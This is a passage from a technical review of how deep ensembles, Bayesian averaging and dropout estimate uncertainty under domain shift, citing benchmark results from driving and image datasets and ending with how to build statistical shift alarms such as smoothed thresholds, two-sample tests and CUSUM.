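As the training set grows, the ratio between this estimate and the Bayesian mutual information provably approaches 1. The estimate has two parts, one from reweighting the data and one from random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A deep ensemble varies only the seeds, so it can capture only the second part.

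Jain and Bates tested four tasks (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, images of skin lesions and news articles) and found that seeds mattered more than data, which favors ensembles. The part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to seeds. The mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble was 83% to 94% of the seed part, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.96.

So Jain and Bates agree with Young that an ensemble measures the randomness of training, but add that, in their tests, this randomness makes up most of a quantity worth measuring. This defence of ensembles is convincing for inputs from the training domain but much weaker for inputs from a new one. The proof assumes that enough data would identify the right parameters, which Jain and Bates acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks. In the two-weight model, more training data would not identify w₂, the only weight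 that matters when the new feature appears. Reweighting summer images also can't produce a snowy one, and their main tests did not include shifted data.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the disagreement caused by random training grows with the error in a new domain, and their results differ between fields. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* used deep ensembles to predict El Niño in a simulated warming climate. Disagreement reliably rose with the errors, but the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process data in the form of linked points, and found that ensemble members kept agreeing as their errors grew. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of deep learning in general, reports that deep ensembles usually beat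 approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks.

### When accurate Bayesian averaging does worse

A more accurate posterior would keep the spread in w₂ that weight decay removes, but this spread can ruin the predictions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared Bayesian averaging using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images. On the most strongly pixelated images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than 5 points better on the original images. The earlier study of HMC by Izmailov and colleagues had found that 720 posterior samples together usually did worse than one ordinary network on corrupted images.

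The explanation starts with dead pixels. In MNIST, the pixels near the edge of the image are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. Let w be a weight that connects such a pixel to the first layer, and W all the other weights. The network multiplies w by zero for every training image, so w is like the weight in the earlier example that affects the output only in snow, and its posterior is the same as its prior. In symbols, if the prior treats w as independent of the rest,

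p(w, W|D) ∝ p(D|W) p(W) · p(w)

A single network trained with weight decay sets w to the prior's peak, which is normally zero.

Now suppose that noise brightens the dead pixel. The change has no effect on the single network, but each posterior sample multiplies the pixel's value by a different random weight. In a linear model with a prior centred on zero, these contributions cancel out on average, so the prediction stays the same and only the uncertainty rises. They don't cancel in a ReLU network. Say a unit normally receives an input of 1, and the bright pixel adds 3 in one sample and subtracts 3 in another. The unit outputs 4 and 0, which average 2, while in the single network it still outputs 1. Later layers then receive signals unlike any in training.

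Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen without dead pixels if some weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, the sum only has to be constant across small patches. Shifting an image sideways preserves these regularities and did little harm, but random noise breaks them. To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the Bayesian average but not the single network. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two performed about equally well.

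Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because each member is a single network trained in the ordinary way with weight decay. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout are also built around this kind of training. Mean-field variational inference is only partly protected. Its accuracy on noisy digits was 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for a single network. But the same protection makes a new domain harder to detect. If every member of an ensemble has a weight of zero for a dead pixel, brightening that pixel can't make their predictions differ.

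### A fault or a warning?

High uncertainty is arguably the correct output from the Bayesian average, because the image breaks a rule that held throughout the training data. The vehicle could use that uncertainty to detect the shift and disregard the prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues reject this defence. They argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not signal near-total ignorance after a small change, and the pixelated images were still easy to recognize. Deep ensembles also show that detection can improve without a loss of accuracy. The Bayesian uncertainty estimates were much less well calibrated than those of deep ensembles under strong corruption, and worse than those of a single network under pixelation and one type of noise.

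For a vehicle, the low accuracy seems to be a fault even when the warning is right, because a car that has left its operational design domain still has to recognize other road users well enough to stop safely. Engineers could take the predictions from an ordinary network and use posterior samples only for the warning. However, samples that react to every broken regularity would probably also react to harmless changes, such as slight sensor noise.

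Izmailov and colleagues proposed two new priors to make the predictions more robust. The first, called EmpCov, gives the first layer's weights a Gaussian prior with covariance

aΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, a sets the scale, ε is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. In directions where the training images never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero. On noisy digits, this raised the accuracy of a convolutional network from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it made little difference in fog or at a different brightness.

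The second prior, SumFilter, deals with these cases by favouring filters whose weights sum to zero. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's output by that constant times the sum of its weights, so the output of a zero-sum filter stays the same. SumFilter greatly improved accuracy on foggy and brightened digits, but not on noisy ones. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) later introduced ShiftMatch, which did better on corrupted images than either EmpCov or plain deep ensembles and also works with ordinary networks.

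These priors are meant to improve predictions, but they may make disagreement a weaker sign of a new domain. In the two-weight model, x₂ never varies in training, so EmpCov would give w₂ almost no variance and the models would nearly agree at (1, 1).

### How the prior decides what is unfamiliar

A prior always contains assumptions about which inputs resemble each other. These are easiest to see in a Gaussian process. A common choice, the RBF kernel, makes the correlation between the answers at two inputs depend on the distance d between them:

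k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. If the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the variance after one noiseless training example is 1 − k². This comes to 0.22 at a distance of half of ℓ, and almost exactly 1 at three times ℓ. With this prior, uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, which is what the three premises promise.

D'Angelo and Henning showed that ordinary network designs do not imply such a prior. An infinitely wide Bayesian ReLU network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, so they could calculate its posterior exactly. Its uncertainty did not follow the location of the training data nearly as well, even in two dimensions. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC, behaved similarly, so approximate inference can't be the only cause of the poor results. When they trained a wide ReLU model to tell pairs of digits apart, some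 test digits had much higher uncertainty than some pictures of clothing, so no uncertainty threshold could separate the two groups completely.

They also gave one network two different priors over its weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainties differed greatly away from the data. Tests on data from the training domain therefore can't show which prior will help detect unfamiliar data.

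A prior that improves prediction can make new domains harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a repeating wave with an RBF prior and with a prior that allowed only repeating functions. The repeating prior had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but it was confident even far from any data. That confidence is justified if the wave continues there.

Engineers face the same choice when they train models so that brightness has little effect on their outputs. This should help the models at dusk, but dusk will then increase their disagreement less. That is a problem if dusk also brings headlight glare, which the models never learned to handle, but not if it only makes the scene darker.

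### Errors that every model shares

For depth and other numerical predictions, we can state exactly what disagreement leaves out. If M members predict values μₘ with an average of μ̄, and the true value is y, then

(1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, and (μ̄ − y)² is the error they share. If three networks put a car at 29, 30 and 31 m when it is really 50 m away, the disagreement is 0.67 and the shared error is 400. Large disagreement proves that at least some members are wrong, but they can all be wrong even when they agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

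Ensemble members can make the same errors because they share training data. If the annotators always labelled a certain kind of kerb as road, every member will learn to do the same. Members may also share a pretrained network. In Jain and Bates's test on skin lesions, all the members used features from the same pretrained network and differed only in a small network on top of it. Such an ensemble has the same weakness as the last-layer Laplace approximation, because its members can't disagree about a change that the shared features don't reflect.

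Networks trained separately from scratch can still share errors if they learn the same shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data with one simple but unreliable clue and several complicated but more reliable ones. Every network relied only on the simple clue, and they misclassified the same examples, so combining them didn't help. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows theoretically that a network with one hidden layer can rely almost exclusively on one clue that separates the classes with a straight boundary, however many more complicated clues there are. On clear summer streets, grey colour may be such a clue for road, and networks that all depend on it could confidently agree that a patch of snow is not road.

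Different random starts help more when several clues are equally simple. The ensembles in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* improved accuracy in that case because they averaged networks that relied on different clues. The benefit also depends on the network's architecture. Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to each training digit that gave away its class, then removed this clue from the test images. An ensemble of ten fully connected networks scored 88.7%, the same as a single network, while an ensemble of convolutional networks scored 73.0%, compared with 48.6% for a single one.

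Engineers can also create diversity deliberately, but this doesn't always help, as the earlier results with bagging showed. Kirsch made ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different sets of its weights. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, but they had still learned from the same images. Giving the members different cues, as Yeo and colleagues did, can keep some of them from relying on a shortcut only if their cues hide it. Detectors with different designs can also fail together, as all five did on the altered stop sign in Experiment 438 of the NIST study.

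No kind of diversity can supply information missing from all the members' training data. In Young's two-region example, the best possible ensemble would have half its members predict each label in B. Its disagreement would then match the true uncertainty, but only data from B could show which half was right.

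## How reliable are the estimates after a domain shift?

Most experiments have found that ensembles give better uncertainty estimates than single networks after a domain shift, but "better" can mean three things. An ensemble may be right more often (accuracy), its confidence may be closer to how often it is right (calibration), or it may more reliably assign higher uncertainty to its errors than to its correct predictions (ranking). A method can improve one of these while making another worse.

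### The first large comparison

Much of the later work builds on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 study by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on damaged copies of the test images. They used 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. The classes stayed the same, so every image still had a correct answer.

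The study compared an ordinary network with deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. It also tested temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T. Engineers choose T on held-out images from the training domain so that confidence matches accuracy there. With logits of 2, 0 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the highest class probability from 0.79 to 0.58. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

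Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the damage increased. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
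| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout's median calibration on CIFAR-10 was slightly better than the ensemble's, but the ensemble was much better calibrated on the harder shifts. The ensemble was also the most accurate method under shift, and five networks were enough for most of the gain.

On ImageNet, dropout more than halved the ordinary network's median ECE but raised the median Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.733 to 0.754. Dropout's probabilities were better calibrated but worse overall, which is why calibration needs to be assessed separately.

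Good calibration in the training domain did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. On a dataset of online ad clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than the ordinary network. Last-layer dropout was no better than the ordinary network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which fits the earlier concern that last-layer methods can't respond to changes that the features don't reflect.

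The ranking of the methods also depended on the dataset. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal MNIST digits but performed best on strongly rotated or displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get variational inference working on ImageNet, so results on very small images are a poor guide to results on larger ones.

Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In a test on bacterial DNA, some sequences came from bacteria outside the training classes, so any answer for them was wrong. Of the best method's predictions with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were correct.

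### From simulated streets to real ones

In 2020, Gustafsson and colleagues trained networks only on synthetic driving images and tested them on real ones. This resembles a change of driving domain much more closely than damaged photographs of single objects do. They compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on two tasks.

The segmentation networks were trained on 2,975 images from Synscapes, a synthetic street dataset, and tested on 500 real images from Cityscapes with the same 19 classes. The other task was depth completion, in which the network receives a camera image and lidar distances for about 4% of its pixels and has to estimate the rest. For this task, the networks were trained on 18,930 frames from Virtual KITTI, a simulated dataset with varied weather and light, and tested on 1,000 frames from KITTI, which was recorded from a real car.

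Earlier comparisons had usually fixed the number of ensemble members or dropout passes, but M. Gustafsson and colleagues varied it from 1 to 16 for segmentation and from 1 to 32 for depth. To see how much the results depended on chance, they trained 26 segmentation networks and 33 depth networks and drew many ensembles from them. For dropout, they repeated the experiment with 8 and 16 trained networks.

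Segmentation accuracy improved with M, generally faster for ensembles, but mIoU stayed between about 40% and 44%. The same kind of network reached 76% when trained on Cityscapes itself, so using more models recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the shift.

In segmentation, **calibration** improved sharply with the first few ensemble members and then levelled off. The ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout stopped improving when it was still somewhat overconfident. In depth completion, calibration improved for ensembles as M increased but got steadily worse for dropout.

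It may seem strange that more dropout passes could harm calibration. If the predictions of a very large number of passes would have a variance of V, the expected variance among M of them is

(1 − 1/M) V

The expected variance across dropout passes is zero for one pass, half of its full value V for two and 94% of V for 16. Adding passes therefore widens the error margins and makes the average less noisy, so the true distance should fall inside the margins more often. If calibration still gets worse, the margins were probably too wide already. One possible reason is the dropout rate, which largely determines the spread and which Gustafsson and colleagues set at 0.5. They acknowledge that careful tuning of dropout could close the gap with ensembles on individual tasks.

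Ensembles had consistently better ranking in depth completion, as measured by the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), but ranking improved with M at a similar rate for both methods.

Gustafsson and colleagues concluded that ensembles should be the new default. Their segmentation ensembles differed slightly from standard ones because every member started from the same feature-extraction network, pretrained on ImageNet, and only the remaining layers had random starting weights.

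Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) found in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* that their segmentation networks did poorly without such pretraining. They therefore built a mixed ensemble from pretrained networks, with three feature extractor designs and two ways of altering the training images. One changed the colours at random, and the other redrew the images in the style of paintings. They tested two shifts, from the video game GTA to Cityscapes and from Cityscapes to BDD, a real driving dataset that includes rain, snow and night.

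| Training data → test data | mIoU, average member | mIoU, ensemble of five | ECE, average member | ECE, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA → GTA | 79.0% | 81.4% | 0.21% | 1.02% |
| GTA → Cityscapes | 41.4% | 44.5% | 6.08% | 1.10% |
| Cityscapes → Cityscapes | 73.8% | 77.0% | 1.16% | 0.29% |
| Cityscapes → BDD | 49.3% | 56.2% | 4.56% | 1.09% |

The ensemble was more accurate than its average member in all four tests, and on BDD it also beat its best member, which scored 52.6%. Ensembling greatly improved calibration after both shifts but worsened it on GTA itself.

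Averaging can explain both effects on calibration, because the top score of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' top scores. Averaging therefore counteracts overconfidence, which is common after a shift. The GTA networks were already almost perfectly calibrated in their home domain, so lowering their confidence probably made them underconfident there.

The ensemble also seems to have ranked its pixels better by confidence. Cygert and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95% of the accepted pixel labels on Cityscapes were right. At that precision, the recall, roughly the share of pixels that a model could still label, was 56.5% for a single large network and 71.2% for the ensemble. Some of this difference comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy, since a model that labels more pixels correctly has more correct labels to accept.

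Changing the training images had a larger effect than building the ensemble. Without colour changes or painting styles, a single network trained on GTA had an mIoU of 25.4% and an ECE of 23.36% on Cityscapes. Random colour changes alone raised the mIoU to 40.4% and lowered the ECE to 6.5%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably improve the training images before training an ensemble of five networks.

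### Realistic shifts and pretrained models

By 2023 many developers fine-tuned a pretrained model instead of training networks from scratch, which could leave ensemble members too similar. Seligmann and colleagues compared methods on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and used fine-tuning for five of them. None of the tasks involved driving. One was to identify animals in photographs from new camera locations, and another was to rate product reviews by new writers.

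One study used a signed version of the expected calibration error (ECE), which subtracts average confidence from accuracy and keeps the sign. A negative value means the model is mostly overconfident, and a positive value means it is mostly underconfident. The ordinary ECE does not distinguish between the two, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous in a car.

For convolutional networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than methods that explore a single solution. This held even when all members started from the same pretrained weights and only their last layers had different starting values. Building the ensemble from SWAG or dropout models instead of ordinary networks improved the results only slightly.

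Ensembles were consistently less confident than single models, but this did not always improve calibration. On the animal photographs, the Laplace approximation was the best calibrated of the single-solution methods. An ensemble of Laplace models was the most underconfident ensemble. The GTA ensemble was similarly underconfident in its training domain.

The results differed on the two text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer language model, and found that ensembles brought essentially no benefit in accuracy or calibration. They suspect that the members started so close together that they all ended in the same basin of the loss, and they note that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was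 significantly more overconfident on the product reviews.

A later experiment shows that transformer ensembles can help if the members don't share their pretraining. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained an image transformer three times with different random seeds, repeating the pretraining on 13 million images each time. A single model was right on 80.67% of ImageNet images and the ensemble on 82.19%. The AUROC for detecting images very different from the training classes rose from 90.75% to 92.05%, but for unfamiliar images more similar to those classes, it rose only from 77.96% to 78.76%.

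These gains are small given that they required three complete rounds of pretraining. The experiment also doesn't prove that shared pretraining caused the failure on text, because the task and the model were different too. Still, a developer who fine-tunes several copies of one large pretrained model for driving shouldn't assume that their disagreement will indicate uncertainty as well as disagreement between separately trained networks does.

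### Recent driving and detection benchmarks

The most recent of these driving comparisons uses MUAD, a set of 10,413 synthetic street images that *MUAD* (2022) introduced for testing several kinds of uncertainty. According to *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023), the training images include day and night scenes, but only the test images contain unknown objects, rain, fog or snow.

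Lafage and colleagues trained segmentation networks on MUAD and averaged the results over three runs. The deep ensemble had four members, and Monte Carlo dropout used ten passes. The table uses the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) to show how well each method ranks errors. AURC averages the error rate among accepted pixels as the system accepts more of them, so lower is better.

| Method | mIoU | ECE | AURC | AUROC for unfamiliar pixels |
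|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.55% | 0.51% | 0.79% | 81.34% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.80% | 1.52% | 1.01% | 83.16% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.93% | 1.58% | 0.63% | 84.03% |

The deep ensemble had the best accuracy, error ranking and AUROC, but its calibration error was three times that of the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the altered images used in training, which can make each network less confident. Averaging the networks' predictions then lowers the confidence further.

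This is compatible with the better calibration that Cygert and colleagues found after a shift. Lafage and colleagues list 551 familiar test images separately from 1,668 unfamiliar ones, and the calibration figures probably describe the familiar ones. If so, the result resembles that of the GTA ensemble tested on GTA. The ensemble was also still fairly well calibrated, with an error of only 1.58%.

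Dropout was worse than the single network at ranking its errors but better at separating unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones, so doing better at one task does not imply doing better at the other. No method separated the pixels well. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, the deep ensemble also flagged 51.4% of the familiar ones, and dropout flagged 49.3%.

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, whereas an object detector can also respond to a shift by reporting fewer boxes. Müller and colleagues studied three detectors in 2026 using COCO-O, which shows the object classes of the COCO photographs in bad weather and in styles such as paintings and tattoos. They measured the predictive entropy of the detected objects. For the detector Faster R-CNN with Monte Carlo dropout, the results were:

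| Test images | mAP | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (home domain) | 0.270 | 0.796 |
| Weather | 0.168 | 1.101 |
| Painting | 0.148 | 1.289 |
| Handmade objects | 0.102 | 1.505 |
| Cartoon | 0.090 | 1.374 |
| Sketch | 0.059 | 1.310 |
| Tattoo | 0.064 | 1.569 |

Entropy was above the home-domain level in every case, but its size predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. Sketches had the lowest mAP, yet their entropy was lower than that of cartoons or handmade objects. On tattoos, mAP fell by 76% and entropy nearly doubled. In bad weather, the shift most relevant to driving, mAP fell by 38% and entropy rose by 38%.

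The other two detectors, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, were much more accurate in the source domain, but their entropy barely changed as their accuracy fell sharply. RT-DETRx lost 69% of its mAP on tattoos. Müller and colleagues interpret the small change in entropy as a sign of overconfidence.

Part of the difference may come from the formula. Faster R-CNN's class probabilities sum to 1, so its entropy can reach several bits. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx give each class a separate probability between 0 and 1, so Müller and colleagues computed a yes-or-no entropy for each class and averaged the results. If one of COCO's 80 classes falls from a probability of 0.95 to 0.5 and the others stay at zero, the entropy for that class rises from 0.29 to 1 bit, but the average rises only from 0.004 to 0.0125. The average more than triples, but the change looks negligible beside Faster R-CNN's numbers. The detectors'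 entropies therefore can't be compared directly in size, so an engineer would need to compare each one with its own normal variation.

A second problem is that the entropy covers only boxes above a confidence threshold. If a detector misses most objects in a strange image and reports only the few clear ones, its average entropy can stay low. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this threshold.

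The experiment also compared dropout with Monte Carlo stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of the network at random. On ordinary COCO images, the best version of YOLOv8x with stochastic depth had an ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.060 for dropout, and ranked its errors better. After the shift, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy and entropy. Better calibration on the original domain again did not produce a clearly stronger response to a new one. The experiment included no deep ensemble, so it doesn't show whether separately trained detectors would have reacted more.

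### Would one recalibrated or larger model do as well?

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation as one of its members. Some of its advantages may be achievable with less computation.

Temperature scaling is the alternative that needs the least computation. In Ovadia and colleagues' results, it lowered the ordinary network's median ECE on CIFAR-10 by 0.078, which is 87% of the ensemble's reduction of 0.090. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, it achieved only 32% of the ensemble's reduction. A temperature that suits the home domain becomes less suitable as the images change, and a driving system can't choose a new one without labelled images from the new domain.

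Recalibration also does very little to improve ranking. When Lafage and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their single image transformer, its AURC on ImageNet fell from 5.00% to 4.99%, while the ensemble reached 4.44%. Scaling slightly lowered the single model's AUROC for very different images, from 90.75% to 90.44%. Recalibrating the ensemble itself brought its calibration error back to the single model's level but reduced its AUROC from 92.05% to 91.18%.

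A single larger network can perform about as well as an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly identical Brier scores and tended to improve on the same images, relative to a single small network. Both results also held on a new set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10.

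Abe and colleagues also found, across 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, that accuracy in the home domain predicted accuracy after a shift, and that ensembles followed the same pattern as single networks. An ensemble was more robust than its members, but only as much as its higher accuracy in the home domain would suggest. The pattern also held for calibration error, and for mixed ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

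Ovadia and colleagues had reached a different conclusion three years earlier, arguing that size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage. Doubling the number of filters in each layer had not made their networks more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. But doubling the filters gives a typical layer only about four times as many weights, while their ensemble of ten networks had ten times as many. The claim by Abe and colleagues also applies only to a single network that is as accurate as the ensemble, and the wider networks were less accurate.

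Dern and colleagues later proved that, for models in which only the last layer learns, an infinite ensemble matches one infinitely wide network. This partly supports Abe and colleagues, but it doesn't provide a way to find a single network of practical size that matches an ensemble of five.

The limited evidence from driving suggests that it can be difficult to match an ensemble by enlarging a single network. In the GTA-to-Cityscapes test by Cygert and colleagues, Xception65 had an mIoU of 41.3% and an ECE of 7.47%. The smaller Xception41, trained in the same way, scored 41.8% and 7.3%, so the extra size brought no benefit. The ensemble reached 44.5% and 1.1%. However, they did not test a single network as large as the whole ensemble.

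For a shift alarm, the most important result from Abe and colleagues concerns disagreement itself. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as

U(p) = 1 − Σₖ p(k)²

and split the ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. Suppose that two members give "road" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with "sidewalk" as the only other class. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction, 0.7 and 0.3, has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement contributes 0.08.

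Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, as expected from the usual argument for ensembles. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted images for which the members had the same average uncertainty. The differences in disagreement between the two groups were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen on shifted images because the individual networks had also become less certain. On these datasets, disagreement would therefore have added little information to an alarm that already used the members' average uncertainty.

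This weakens the case that disagreement specifically signals a new domain, but it doesn't rule this out for driving. The shifted sets contained damaged images or new photographs of the same classes, and many were close to the training data. The comparison also used averages over many images, so disagreement could still distinguish unfamiliar snow from a blurred object in individual cases. A developer can check whether this happens often enough to matter by testing an alarm with and without the disagreement score on recordings from the new domain.

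## How can uncertainty scores raise an alarm about a shift?

A shift alarm is a rule that uses uncertainty scores to report that a system has probably left its training domain. Before choosing a rule, engineers have to decide which of three questions it should answer:

- **Is this frame unusual?** The alarm judges one image on its own.
- **Has the stream of frames changed?** The alarm compares many recent images with many from the training domain.
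- **Has accuracy fallen?** The alarm should ignore any change that the perception model can cope with.

Unusual frames do not always mean that the stream has shifted. A mattress on the motorway makes a few frames unusual, but the stream soon returns to normal. The stream can also shift without any single frame looking strange, as may happen in a city centre full of cyclists.

A change in the stream may also do no harm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and gave it photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of handwritten digits with blacked-out corners, which a simple network still classified almost perfectly, probably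 because the digits are in the middle. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on the inputs alone can be too sensitive for this reason.

People are also poor at guessing which changes are harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) found that moving digits sideways, which looks trivial, hurt a network more than blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them. A harmful change also may not raise the uncertainty score. In the NIST study, the five detectors agreed with each other because they all missed the altered stop sign.

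### From a score to a threshold

Suppose that the system has already combined the pixel or box scores of each frame into one number, u. A basic alarm takes four steps to build:

1. Record u on held-out drives from the training domain. The training images themselves won't do, because the models have fitted them and may disagree less on them than on new images of the same streets.
2. Choose a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of these scores.
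3. Smooth the scores over a time window, and set the threshold again for the smoothed scores.
4. Test whether the recent scores differ from the held-out ones.

A threshold alone is not enough. By design, 1% of ordinary frames exceed the 99th percentile. At 10 frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so about 360 would raise a false alarm. Reducing this to one false alarm in ten hours would require a threshold that only one ordinary frame in 360,000 exceeds. Engineers would need millions of held-out frames to estimate that threshold with any precision.

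Smoothing removes brief spikes. A common choice is the exponentially weighted moving average:

zₜ = λuₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.1, the newest frame has a weight of 10% and the frame from one second earlier about 3.5%. If the frames were independent, the standard deviation of z would be 23% of that of u. But z also reacts more slowly, taking about 0.7 seconds to cover half of a sudden jump in u.

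### Why neighbouring frames are weak evidence

At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m between frames, so each image shows almost the same scene as the last. Treating frames as independent can therefore greatly underestimate the false alarm rate. Suppose an alarm requires five frames in a row with scores above the 99th percentile. If frames were independent, the chance of this would be 0.01⁵, or about one false alarm in 32 years of continuous driving. But a strange billboard that stays in view for two seconds produces 20 high scores in a row, so every such billboard sets off the alarm.

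If the correlation between two frames shrinks by a factor ρ with each frame that separates them, the average of n frames is about as informative as the average of

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, the 600 frames in a minute are worth about 15. Even this may be generous, because all frames from one drive share the same weather, and a hundred hours recorded in one sunny week tell us little about ordinary rain.

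The safest approach is to replay complete held-out drives, count the separate alarms per hour and adjust the threshold until the rate is tolerable. Counting separate alarms accounts for correlation between frames. Twenty high frames caused by one billboard count as a single alarm, so the 360 frames above might produce only 18 alarms.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test can check whether the stream has changed by comparing the full distribution of recent scores with that of the held-out scores. The test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, and rejects this assumption if a difference at least as large as the observed one would be too unlikely if that were true.

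The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = maxᵤ |F_home(u) − F_new(u)|

where F(u) is the share of scores at or below u. If 90% of the held-out scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the last minute's are, Z is at least 0.30. With 10,000 held-out scores and 600 new ones, all independent, any gap above about 0.057 is significant at the 5% level. If the 600 frames are worth only 15, the limit is roughly 0.35, and a gap of 0.30 no longer proves anything.

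Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of applying such tests to images. The best was to run a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's softmax outputs. Running K tests gives K chances of a false alarm, so they used the Bonferroni correction and reported a shift only if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K, which is 0.005 for ten classes.

They simulated many shifts on small images, including noise, rotation and missing classes. This method detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. It needed 20 images to detect more than half of the large shifts and 10,000 to detect more than half of the small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, which matters for a car that only occasionally meets something unfamiliar.

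With enough data, a two-sample test also detects differences that don't matter in practice. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To judge whether a shift is harmful, they train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, have people label the images it most confidently calls new, and measure the original model's accuracy on those images. This required roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling every image.

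### Testing again and again

A vehicle has to test for a shift repeatedly as it drives, so false alarms accumulate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every minute, produces three false alarms an hour on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the same effect with an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but quickly rose above that when they rechecked it as data arrived.

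Sequential tests are designed for continuous checking. The best known is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which comes from factory quality control. It keeps a running total of how far the scores have been above normal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ − μ₀ − k)

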